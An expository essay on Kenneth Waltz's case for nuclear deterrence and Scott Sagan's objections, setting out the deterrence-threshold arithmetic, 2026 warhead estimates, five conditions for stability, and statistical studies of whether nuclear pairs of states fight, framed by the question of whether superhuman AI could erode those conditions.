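# Waltz's conditions for nuclear stability and whether superhuman AI would erode them

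## Nuclear deterrence and the dispute between Waltz and Sagan

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it throughout the Cold War, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. Political scientists disagree about how much deterrence contributed to the absence of war between the great powers since 1945, and whether it would keep working if more states had nuclear weapons.

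Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), an American political scientist, argued that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious and that their slow spread to more states would do more good than harm. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, replied that the people and organizations in charge of the weapons are too fallible for this to hold. Waltz's case rests on five conditions: a state's weapons must survive an attack, the attacker must be unable to stop the retaliation, nobody may fire by mistake, leaders must find it easy to work out the consequences of an attack, and a state building its first weapons must get through the vulnerable years without a rival attacking it. Several of these conditions depend on limits to what a military can find, intercept or predict, and artificial intelligence (AI) might shift those limits.

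### Deterrence by punishment

A state can discourage an attack by building defences so strong that attacking looks hopeless, or by threatening to hurt the attacker so badly that winning would not be worth it. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) used "deterrence" only for the threat of punishment, because to deter someone literally means to stop him by frightening him. The Maginot Line, France's chain of forts facing Germany, was defence in this sense, since Germany risked only heavy losses in the assault itself. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles is a deterrent. It cannot stop an incoming warhead, but an attacker who takes the territory he wanted may lose several cities an hour later.

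Before 1945, the ability to defeat an enemy and the ability to hurt it were hard to separate. Slantchev (2014) explains in *National Security Strategy* that a state's power to hurt its enemy depended on getting past the enemy's defences, so armies generally had to win before they could do the most harm. A state with nuclear weapons can punish an enemy without first defeating it, even while losing every battle.

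Deterrence depends in part on how severe the punishment would be. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and Slantchev puts the deaths at about 140,000. Seven years later the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, which had a yield of 10.4 megatons (million tons of TNT), roughly 700 times as much. Slantchev also cites a 1962 estimate that a 20-megaton bomb dropped on Boston would kill a million of the city's 2.8 million people within minutes and fatally injure another 1.1 million. He gives the top yield now in American service as 1.2 megatons, so one modern warhead would do less damage, but an attacker has to reckon with more than one.

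Strategists call harm on this scale *unacceptable damage*, meaning harm so great that no likely gain from attacking would be worth it. Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter. The *deterrence threshold* is the lowest probability of retaliation at which attacking stops being worthwhile. If G is the gain from attacking and D is the damage from retaliation, the threshold is G/D, so it falls as D rises. For example, if a leader considers the damage a hundred times as great as the gain, a one in a hundred chance of retaliation is enough to make attacking not worthwhile.

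### First strikes, and the forces that survive them

A *first strike* is an attack that opens a nuclear war, usually aimed at the enemy's nuclear forces. In the early Cold War, when both sides relied on bombers, the obvious example was a surprise raid on the other side's airfields while the planes were still on the ground. If a first strike leaves the victim unable to retaliate, it is a *disarming strike*. (Slantchev and many other writers call the ability to carry one out a "first-strike capability", which is easy to misread. Any state with a nuclear weapon can strike first. Very few could hope to disarm anyone.)

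A *second-strike force* consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. The standard example is the missile submarine, because it is very hard to find. Land-based missiles in hardened silos and bombers already in the air can also survive, but less reliably. Deterrence depends on the number of weapons left after the attack, which may be a small part of the arsenal. Slantchev points out that the superpowers' planners might expect to lose 80 per cent of their weapons before they could respond, in answer to the complaint that the superpowers built enough bombs to destroy the world several times over.

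Under *mutual assured destruction*, each side has a second-strike force that could inflict unacceptable damage on the other. Neither gains much by striking first, since it would still suffer retaliation.

*Counterforce* means targeting the enemy's nuclear weapons and command, for example its missile silos, rather than attacking its cities to kill their inhabitants. Silos are harder to destroy than cities, and Slantchev estimates that a silo takes two warheads and a city takes one. The usual purpose of counterforce is *damage limitation*, which means reducing the harm that retaliation would do, either by destroying weapons before launch or by intercepting them in flight. An attacker may also target the enemy's *command system*, because surviving missiles are of little use if nobody can send them the order to fire. The command system consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures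 through which a state receives warning of an attack, controls its weapons and orders their use.

A *preventive war* is an attack by a state that expects, from a trend over years, that its rival will be stronger later. The rival may have no plan to attack anyone. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, some Americans discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up. Slantchev says the idea never made much progress, mainly because a democracy would find it extremely difficult to begin a nuclear war in cold blood. A *pre-emptive strike* is an attack on a rival that seems to be about to attack. For example, a government in a crisis might see crews loading nuclear bombs onto the other side's aircraft and decide to hit the airfield that night. Pre-emption is a response to fear over hours or days, and it can happen even when the rivals' relative strength is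 not changing.

Pre-emption is especially dangerous because each side's fear of a first strike increases the other's. If American bombers are vulnerable, the Soviet Union has a reason to strike them in a crisis. The Americans know this and have a reason to strike first, the Soviets know that the Americans know, and each round of reasoning makes waiting look worse. Specialists use *crisis stability* for the opposite situation, in which neither side sees an advantage in going first. A state can therefore be safer when its enemy's weapons, as well as its own, are safe from attack.

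### The debate

Waltz belonged to the realist school of international relations, which starts from the fact that states have no government above them and must look after their own security. He set out his view of nuclear weapons in a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies published as Adelphi Paper 171. He counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, after 35 years of the nuclear age, and expected that there would someday be ten, twelve or eighteen. He thought it fortunate that the weapons were spreading slowly, because rapid change of any kind can be unsettling.

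In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, Waltz (1990) argued against the common beliefs that deterrence is fragile and that its failure would mean Armageddon. He called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace".

The dispute took its familiar form in 1995, when Waltz and Sagan debated each other in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*. Waltz kept his old slogan that more may be better, and Sagan answered that "more will be worse". A second edition followed in 2003. Waltz kept his general argument but changed his examples to follow current events. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest's review of a later edition, notes that his example of a state that nuclear weapons would supposedly make more cautious was Libya in 1995 and later became Iraq.

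Waltz predicts what states will do from their interests. A government that wants to survive can see that a serious attack on a nuclear-armed rival risks its own destruction, and he expects it to act accordingly, whatever its ideology or its leader's temperament. He also cites the historical record, asking why new nuclear states should do to one another what the old ones have not. Sagan bases his predictions on how military organizations behave. The officers and technicians who handle the weapons have routines and interests of their own, which may not produce the safe and rational control that Waltz's argument depends on. Waltz and Sagan could therefore agree about what a sensible state ought to do with its nuclear weapons and still disagree about whether real states will do it.

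Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington security think tank, called the contest unfair. In Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), he observed that Sagan needs to be right only once, while Waltz must be right every time. This criticism has some merit given the stakes, but it is a little harsh on Waltz, whose claim was comparative. He thought gradual spread was better than either no spread or rapid spread, and he expected that if deterrence failed, the fighting would probably die down quickly. One nuclear explosion would badly damage his position, but it would not settle whether a world with fewer nuclear states would have seen more or worse wars.

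### The nuclear states in 2026

The seven nuclear states that Waltz counted have become nine, with the addition of Pakistan, which he expected, and North Korea. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) put the world total at about 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026 in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. In the table below, the military stockpile covers warheads that armed forces hold for possible use. The total inventory also includes retired warheads that are still intact and awaiting dismantlement.

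| State | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

These are estimates, and some are much more reliable than others. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, and most of the nine nuclear states publish almost nothing about their arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same totals in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), but Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both sets of estimates, so the agreement is not an independent check. The estimates of Russia's stockpile give a better sense of the uncertainty. In March 2026 the head of US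 Strategic Command put it at about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is more likely (*World nuclear forces*, 2026).

Most warheads are in storage. According to SIPRI, about 4,012 are on missiles or at bomber bases, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a state with missiles on high alert can plan to *launch on warning*, or fire after sensors indicate an attack but before any missiles land.

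In 1981 Waltz was writing about a *bipolar* world, which has two great powers, rather than a *multipolar* one, which has more than two. By warhead numbers the world still looks bipolar, though less so each year. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. China has gone from around 600 warheads to around 620 in a year, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The US Department of Defense has predicted that China will pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, but SIPRI notes that this would still be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile.

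Treaties now do little to limit nuclear arsenals. New START, the 2010 agreement that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

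### Superhuman AI and the AI capability gap

*Superhuman AI* here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at a given kind of research, intelligence, cyber or planning work. A system might be superhuman at finding flaws in software and still be worse than a trained analyst at guessing where a submarine has gone. The definition does not require consciousness or general intelligence.

An *AI capability gap* is a lead in AI large enough to give one state military means that its rival cannot match or counter in time. If one state's AI could find its rival's mobile missile launchers in satellite images, and the rival needed two years to learn how to hide them again, there would be a gap for those two years. If the rival could fool the system within a month using inflatable decoys, there would be hardly any gap, however far ahead the first state's AI was. Two states could also both have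 superhuman AI with no gap between them.

Even without any gap, AI can affect deterrence through its use in command systems, which has already begun. Kristensen and Korda report that AI now helps develop and operate many of these systems. Analysts assume that it mainly does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and is not used for targeting, crisis advice or launch authority, but the secrecy around command systems makes that assumption hard to check. At the level of heads of government, Trump said he and Xi agreed that it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times.

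## How Waltz argues from costly war to peace

Waltz begins his 1981 paper by asking why the major states had gone 35 years without a general war by 1980, when only 21 years had separated the First World War from the Second. He looked for what was new about the post-war world and settled on two features. There were now only two great powers, and they had nuclear weapons. He thought both helped keep the peace, but for different reasons.

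### Two great powers instead of several

Great powers in a multipolar world depend on allies they cannot easily count on. Waltz argues that such a world has too many powers for anyone to draw fixed lines between friend and enemy, but few enough that a defection matters. Each government has to guess how strong the other states are, which side they will join and how long they will stay. Most of this guesswork disappears in a bipolar world, because each great power supplies nearly all of its own strength. In 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending, and the United States for about 60 per cent of NATO's. West Germany came second in NATO with 11.5 per cent. Losing an ally would not have put either great power in mortal danger.

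Waltz illustrated the difference with two crises in a late 1980s essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*. In 1914 Germany had to follow when Austria-Hungary marched, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal without American agreement. Unlike Germany, the United States could oppose its allies, and it put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because Britain and France needed American protection far more than the United States needed theirs.

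When there are only two great powers, each also knows where the danger comes from. When there are five, each can hope that another will deal with an aggressor, and the aggressor can hope that the rest will fail to unite, as Germany's leaders hoped before both world wars. After 1945, the United States had no other power it could leave to deal with the Soviet Union. Waltz remarks that when North Korea invaded the South, President Truman could hardly say, as Neville Chamberlain had of Czechoslovakia, that his country knew nothing of a faraway people.

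The typical vice of a bipolar world is overreaction, because each power tends to see any loss as the other's gain. Waltz considers this the lesser evil. Miscalculation can bring on a general war, while overreaction costs money for unneeded weapons and at worst "the fighting of limited wars". (This is a mild way to describe Korea and Vietnam, which between them killed millions of people.)

None of this reasoning involves nuclear weapons. Waltz's general theory, neorealism, distinguishes causes in the structure of the international system, above all the number of great powers, from causes at the level of individual states. Bipolarity is a structural cause, and nuclear weapons are a state-level one. In the later essay he says bipolarity alone can hardly account for the long peace. The Americans and Soviets distrusted each other so deeply that, in an earlier age, one of their crises might well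 have ended in war.

Waltz's 1981 paper does not always separate the effects of nuclear weapons from those of bipolarity. At one point he contrasts "conventional-multipolar" worlds with "nuclear-bipolar" ones, which differ in both respects. Most of his evidence has the same problem. The Soviet Union had the bomb by 1949, only four years into the bipolar period, so it is hard to tell from the Cold War how much each cause contributed to the peace.

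If the two causes are separate, they could conflict. More nuclear states might mean more great powers, and the world would then lose the benefits of bipolarity. Waltz did not expect this, because a great power needs economic, political and geographic strength as well as weapons. At the time, the United States produced about a quarter of the world's goods and the Soviet Union about half as much. Japan's output was close to the Soviet Union's, but Japan could not compete militarily.

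The middle powers also could not catch up by joining together, because nuclear forces do not add up as armies do. The quality of the warheads, missiles, sensors and command systems matters more than their number, so combining several modest forces does not make an advanced one. The partners would also have to share the decision to fire. That decision might be suicidal for all of them, and Waltz agreed with Charles de Gaulle that only a national government can make it.

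This part of the forecast has held up well. The bipolar order did end, but not because smaller states acquired nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 while it still had tens of thousands of warheads, and China has risen mainly through economic growth. Waltz's nuclear argument can stand without bipolarity, but nuclear deterrence must then keep the peace alone, including in regions where several nuclear states watch one another. Cimbala (2017) doubts in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that a multipolar world of regional nuclear rivalries would be as manageable as the Cold War was.

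### What nuclear weapons add

Waltz assumes that war becomes less likely as its cost rises relative to what a state could gain. Conventional war often looks like an acceptable risk because defeat is uncertain, distant and limited. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 hoping that Germany would defeat the Soviet Union, that the Americans would be busy in Europe, and that after a year or two of defensive fighting they would tire and accept a compromise. Each of these was possible, but it was not very probable that all of them would happen. In 1914 Germany and France believed their forces were about even, yet both hoped to win.

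Waltz argues that a nuclear-armed state is more likely to retaliate when the prize is more important and the attacker is closer to taking it. An attacker can therefore safely aim only for small gains, which are not worth a war. Waltz also expects nuclear weapons to make leaders think harder before they act. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s with vague plans and little information because they expected an easy victory. He contrasts this with the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis.

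Nuclear weapons also remove a reason for conquest. A country that relies on conventional defence wants land so that it can retreat while it wears the invader down. Some countries have attacked to make themselves safer. Germany before 1914 faced France on one side and Russia on the other, and the Schlieffen Plan called for it to defeat France before Russia could mobilize. A state that can punish any invader with missiles gains little security from more territory. It may still want the land for other reasons, but Waltz thinks a major cause of war has gone.

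Waltz also argues that people usually care more about keeping their own territory than about taking someone else's. The attacker knows this, and so has reason to fear that the defender will accept greater risks.

Finally, rivals with second-strike forces have little need to compare their strength. A state that can destroy its rival's cities after absorbing an attack can still do so if the rival builds more missiles, whereas a tank force that was adequate last year may be too small if the enemy has doubled its own. Waltz put the American arsenal in 1981 at about 10,000 warheads and the Soviet one at 6,000, and thought the ratio made neither side better or worse off.

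New technology matters less for the same reason. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because it could outrange and outgun them, but a new missile does not make an old one obsolete, since missiles do not fight each other. Waltz took this point from the strategist Bernard Brodie and added that missiles do have to survive an attack by other missiles, and that a breakthrough in missile defence would change the conclusion. His argument therefore allowed for technological progress, as long as it did not make weapons much easier to destroy on the ground or to stop in the air.

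### The deterrence threshold

Waltz writes that a country in a conventional world can sensibly attack if it believes success is probable, but in a nuclear world only if it believes success is assured. The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose the attacker gains G if the victim does not retaliate, and suffers a net loss of L if the victim does. If the attacker puts the probability of retaliation at p, the expected result of attacking is

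(1 − p)G − pL

and this is negative whenever

p > G/(G + L).

The right-hand side, the deterrence threshold, equals G/D, where D is the full damage from retaliation. L is the damage that remains after subtracting the gain, so D = G + L.

Suppose G = 1 and L = 2, as might be the case in a conventional war. The threshold is one third, so an attacker who is 70 per cent confident of escaping retaliation should go ahead, if this is all he cares about. If L = 1,000, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, and the attacker has to be more than 99.9 per cent sure. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can say how many provinces a city is worth. But once L is large, its exact value makes little practical difference. The threshold is about 0.2 per cent when L is 500 and about 0.02 per cent when L is 5,000, and no general could honestly promise that the risk of retaliation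 was below either figure. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command told Kennedy's government that an air strike would certainly destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee the other 10 per cent.

(The formula treats not attacking as free. A leader who thinks that the enemy is about to strike faces a worse choice.)

Retaliation happens only if some of the victim's weapons survive, the survivors reach their targets, and somebody gives the order to fire them. Suppose an attacker puts the chance of survival at 20 per cent, the chance that the surviving weapons get through at 50 per cent, and the chance that the victim's leaders would order retaliation at 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives a p of 1 per cent, which is still ten times the threshold when L is 1,000. To make a deliberate attack worthwhile by lowering p, superhuman AI would have to bring at least one of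 those chances very close to zero, or a leader would have to believe that it had, because p is the attacker's own estimate and may be wrong.

The formula also shows that two of Waltz's claims are compatible, though they seem to conflict. He praises bipolarity for reducing uncertainty, because uncertainty and miscalculation cause wars, but he also says that deterrence requires "uncertainty of response, not certainty". The claims concern different kinds of uncertainty. An attacker who is sure that retaliation would do immense damage will be deterred even if he has no idea whether p is 1 per cent or 90 per cent, because every value in that range is above the threshold.

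Even a vague estimate of the damage is enough. An attacker who thinks L is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 should use the average, 505, which still gives a threshold of about 0.2 per cent. In a conventional war the threshold is much higher, so p may well lie close to it, and a small error in judging the enemy can then make a bad bet look good.

A remaining weakness is that the argument needs leaders who take a one-in-a-hundred chance seriously, and people often treat such a chance as zero. Waltz thinks it is enough for leaders to dread catastrophe, even if they can't do the calculation, and he expects nuclear weapons to inspire that dread in almost anyone.

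### How much damage is unacceptable

L is immense only if the surviving weapons can do enough harm. Waltz reports that Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, variously defined "enough" as the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half to two-thirds of Soviet industry.

Waltz calls American estimates of this kind "absurdly high". He asks whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons at the risk of two surviving bombs falling on Tripoli and Benghazi. To deter a large country, he thinks a state must be able to threaten a few more cities. A major attack on the ten largest Soviet cities would have hit about a quarter of the country's industrial capacity and urban population. In 1974 Geoffrey Kemp concluded that China could probably carry out an attack on that scale.

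In 1979 an analyst writing as Justin Galen was less confident about China. He counted 120 to 160 Chinese missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, and thought the Soviets had almost certainly located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that "virtually all" was not good enough. He asked what Soviet aim could be worth losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, with no way to be sure that Moscow would not be destroyed too.

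Waltz had a further objection to McNamara's fractions. He accepted that a defence secretary might need such figures to budget for missiles, but he did not think that a government facing a nuclear-armed rival compares the expected damage with a fixed limit. He thought leaders stop looking for ways to win once they are wondering whether they will lose two cities or ten. They hold back because they cannot know how much damage their country would suffer, and because the amount would depend mainly on the enemy's restraint.

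Waltz's low figure has some support from people who held office. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that leaders would recognize in advance that a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities was "a catastrophic blunder". *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd, 2016) argues that American leaders still think this way. Boyd borrows the economists' idea that what people buy shows what they want. The United States has paid for radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union and about 1,400 scanning portals at its own ports. It has also spent heavily on missile defence, and it invaded Iraq partly because it feared a nuclear programme. Boyd concludes that a state able to set off one bomb in an American city may be able to deter the United States.

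The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. A government that installs detectors is trying to avoid a disaster, and it gives up little except money. In a war over an ally or its own survival, it may have to choose between the risk of losing a city and some other terrible outcome. The spending suggests that L in the formula is very large, but it is not evidence about G. Boyd replies to this objection that one mind could hardly hold such different attitudes to a nuclear attack. But a leader who expects to gain nothing in one case and a great deal in the other could quite easily hold both.

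Boyd's other evidence makes his conclusion harder to accept. He argues that American nuclear forces look best suited to a pre-emptive strike on Russian or Chinese weapons, but preparing for one would make little sense if retaliation with even a single surviving warhead were unacceptable. He suspects that American leaders do not mean what this posture implies. He may be right, but a Russian or Chinese planner could not rely on it. The threat of losing one or two cities would probably stop almost any attack made for gain, but it is less clear that it would stop a leader who thought his country's survival was at stake. Waltz accepts that a state needs some minimum force, though he says nobody can specify it precisely.

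### Whether anyone would retaliate

A threat of retaliation may deter an attack, but carrying it out afterwards may be pointless. Destroying the enemy's cities will not bring back the dead, and it may provoke him into firing the weapons he has kept in reserve. A ruthless attacker might therefore expect his victim to do nothing. Some Americans worried about this in the 1970s, as Soviet forces drew level with their own. They imagined a Soviet strike on missile silos, airfields and submarines in port that left an American president with thousands of warheads but no good reason to use them.

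Waltz argues that the threat of retaliation works even if a calm leader would never carry it out, because no government can be sure that another will stay rational after a nuclear attack. He does not claim that retaliation would be rational. He draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about the "threat that leaves something to chance". Brodie preferred to set rationality aside and ask how governments behave in the presence of awesome dangers, and he answered "very carefully".

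Waltz therefore focuses on whether an attacker would risk retaliation, and considers it a mistake to ask why the victim would retaliate. Suppose a Soviet leader had been 95 per cent sure that the Americans would do nothing. The remaining 5 per cent chance of retaliation would still have been about 50 times the threshold when L is 1,000. For the attack to be worthwhile, he would have had to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the American president would not retaliate.

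This reply is strong, but it works less well against a limited attack that spares the cities. Boyd points out that a country may have little left to lose after a nuclear strike, which would make its leaders as hard to deter as terrorists. That is plausible if the strike has killed tens of millions of people. But a country that has lost only some remote silos and a few bomber bases still has nearly everything to lose, so its leaders have reason to hold back. The attacker would still be relying on their self-control under extreme stress, and might misjudge how limited the strike had looked to them.

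The credibility problem also arises when a state is losing a conventional war and must decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. Waltz relies on the difference in will between attacker and defender, which he calls the "balance of resolve", Glenn Snyder's phrase. He thinks this favours weak states, because they could lose so much so quickly that an enemy will readily believe they would fire, even if they expected nuclear retaliation.

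Protecting an ally is harder because the attacker must see that the protector considers the ally a vital interest, and the ally must be politically stable enough for the threat to come clearly from outside. Britain and France kept their own weapons partly because they doubted that the United States would risk its cities for theirs. Waltz thought that Western Europe worried too much. In his view, the United States might well have retaliated for a major Soviet attack there, and that possibility was enough to deter one.

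This argument assumes that everyone can tell the attacker from the defender. In its review of the debate with Sagan, The National Interest objects that they often cannot. In 1914 Germany invaded Belgium, but Russia had already ordered a general mobilization, knowing that this made war almost inevitable. In 1939 neither Hitler nor Britain intended to start a war with the other, and each hoped that the other would give way over Poland. If both had had nuclear weapons, it is not obvious which of them the threat of retaliation would have stopped.

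The review then uses Waltz's reasoning against him. If I am sure that my rival will back down rather than risk nuclear war, I can make demands without risk. If my rival is equally sure about me, neither of us will back down. Schelling called such confrontations "contests in risk-taking", in which the side more willing to let events get out of control has the advantage. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned in 1961 that one quick way to have a nuclear war was for both sides to be convinced that neither would fight.

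This shows that the formula is incomplete, not that a deliberate nuclear attack would benefit the attacker. The formula describes one attacker making one decision. In a crisis, both governments make many decisions, and each may add only a little to the danger, so a leader can reject war at every stage and still end up in one.

Waltz's partial answer is that nuclear weapons push states to work out whose interests are vital instead of fighting over the question. He points to the care both superpowers took in Central Europe. But he accepts that deterrence does not cover territory that is "shadowy and disputed". Israel could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an invasion of Israel itself, but not for an attack on the land it had occupied. This is a large exception, since neighbours often fight over land that both claim.

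### The five conditions

Waltz and Sagan each list three requirements for deterrence, and Waltz's are about the weapons. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and retaliate. Its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. And the weapons must not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

Sagan starts earlier, with the period when one state has the bomb and its rival is still building one. The state that is ahead must not start a preventive war then. After that, both states must have forces that could survive a first strike and still do unacceptable damage. Finally, as Waltz also requires, the arsenals must not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

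Neither list is complete. Waltz discusses preventive war at length but leaves it off his list because it is not a property of the weapons. Sagan does not list early firing separately, though a state that must launch its missiles on warning to save them does not really have a survivable force. Both assume that the surviving weapons will reach their targets. Sagan quotes Waltz as saying that nobody can stop the delivery of fairly large numbers of warheads, now or "as far into the future as anyone can see". In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz says flatly that no defence against nuclear weapons is possible. His earlier caveat about a breakthrough in missile defence suggests that the ability of surviving weapons to reach their targets should be a separate condition.

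Waltz's argument also depends on leaders being able to foresee the harm they would suffer if they attacked, and fearing it. Sagan quotes him as saying that peace rests on "easy calculations" that a political leader or a man in the street could make. Combining the two lists and adding their unstated assumptions gives the five conditions Waltz's case requires.

| Condition | In Waltz's argument | In Sagan's list |
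|---|---|---|
| 1. Enough forces survive an attack | Listed; the force need only appear able to survive | Listed |
| 2. Retaliation gets through | Assumed, barring a breakthrough in missile defence | Implied by the ability to do unacceptable damage |
| 3. No early, accidental or unauthorized firing | Listed as two requirements | Accidental and unauthorized use listed |
| 4. The calculation is simple and leaders fear the cost | Central to the argument but not listed | Not listed |
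| 5. No preventive war in the transition | Discussed but not listed | Listed first |

The first two conditions keep p above the threshold. The fourth requires leaders to see that p is above the threshold and to care. The third concerns accidents, because a weapon can go off by accident even when every leader is deterred. The fifth covers the years before the new nuclear state can retaliate, when p is at or near zero.

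Sagan objects that real states will not meet these conditions. The National Interest argues that this concedes too much to Waltz, because if well-managed nuclear weapons would keep the peace, then Waltz is right in principle and the only remaining question is how well states manage them.

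## What the record shows about nuclear weapons and war

Two of Waltz's predictions can be checked against history. He expected that nuclear-armed states would not fight major wars with one another, and that once they had second-strike forces, they would gain nothing by racing to build more.

According to The National Interest, Waltz wrote that among nuclear states "only limited wars can be fought" and that the probability of a major war "approaches zero". Some who agreed with him went further. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, quotes the political scientist Devin Hagerty, who thought no law in international relations theory was more "ironclad" than that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other. Because Waltz thought limited wars were still possible, a single small war between nuclear states would refute only Hagerty's claim.

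### Comparing pairs of states

No two nuclear states have fought a major war so far. To try to learn whether they would have fought one without the weapons, political scientists have compared pairs of states. Each entry in their data covers one pair in one year, for example India and Pakistan in 1995. It records whether the two fought, how many had nuclear weapons, and other things that might affect the risk of war, such as the distance between them.

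In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states and found that the odds of war were much lower when both had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were more likely when only one did. *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward 2017), a student paper at the US Air War College, reports Rauchhaus's 95 per cent confidence interval for the first effect, in which the odds of war between two non-nuclear states were 893,000 to 8,531,000 times the odds between two nuclear ones.

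History since 1945 is too short to support a rate as low as one in a million. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, count 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, with a combined total of 1,115 years. Steward attributes the figure to *separation*, a statistical problem that arises when one group in the data has no wars. An ordinary regression then has no finite best estimate, because the fit keeps improving as the estimated odds approach zero. The number it reports may depend mainly on where the software stopped.

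Bell and Miller (2015) reexamined the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* using Firth logit, a form of regression that penalizes extreme estimates and so gives a finite answer even when a group has no wars. They found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Bell and Miller (2013) had already traced the earlier result to a computational error that inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. They also pointed out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other, since most are far apart and even a conventional war between great powers would be very expensive.

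Nuclear weapons may still make war less likely. "Not significantly less likely" means only that the data cannot rule out an effect of zero, and Steward notes that the uncertainty around Bell and Miller's estimate is large. Bell and Miller also leave open that nuclear weapons may deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest, which is close to what Waltz claimed.

Waltz also expected nuclear weapons to make their owners, especially weak states, more cautious. The evidence is mixed. Bell and Miller found that nuclear states had more low-level clashes with non-nuclear ones, mainly with opponents they had not fought before, and concluded that states with the bomb widen their interests and run into new rivals. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, objects that this finding depends heavily on including every pair of states in the world and pooling them in one model. An older counterexample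 in The National Interest is that Soviet foreign policy hardened soon after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, and the winter of 1950–51 was one of the darkest of the Cold War.

The behaviour of nuclear states' opponents fits Waltz better. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that these opponents held back from violence, although crises were about as common as before. Steward lists Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Argentina among the states that attacked a nuclear power or its territory anyway. But Egypt and Syria wanted land that Israel had occupied in 1967, and Argentina wanted the Falkland Islands. Waltz never claimed that deterrence would protect such territory.

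Some of the fighting may have moved elsewhere. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies disagreed because they left out indirect conflict, such as two states backing opposite sides in someone else's war. They found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. This is consistent with Waltz's prediction, but such a peace is worth less to people living where these wars are fought.

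### Few cases and no control world

The choice of comparison group can decide the result. Bailo and Goldsmith's data include 13,813 pairs with no nuclear weapons on either side, and most of them, like Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. On a conflict scale from 0 to 6, the non-nuclear pairs average 0.01 and the nuclear pairs average 0.25. It is likelier that states with dangerous enemies are the ones that build the bomb than that nuclear weapons cause conflict. Many nuclear pairs are also poor tests of deterrence. 25 of the 44, including allies such as Britain and France, had no conflict at all.

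A rough calculation shows that the strength of the evidence depends heavily on which pairs are counted. The five nuclear pairs with the most conflict, among them India and Pakistan and the two superpowers, contribute 193 pair-years. If rivals like these would have had a 1 in 50 chance of war each year without nuclear weapons, about four wars should have occurred. The chance of none would be only 2 per cent, which looks like good evidence for Waltz. All 44 pairs together contribute 1,115 pair-years. If a typical pair has a 1 in 5,000 chance of war each year, the expected number of wars is about 0.2, and there is an 80 per cent chance of no wars even if the weapons make no difference. Both rates are illustrative, but a researcher cannot determine from the data which kind of pair is the right comparison.

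With so few cases, a single war also changes the result considerably. If the fighting at Kargil in 1999 counts as a war between nuclear states, the 2 per cent becomes a 10 per cent chance of seeing at most one war. Kargil is hard to classify, however. The University of Alabama's conflict researchers note that in the standard data it belongs to a confrontation that began in 1993, and that it became a war only for Pakistan.

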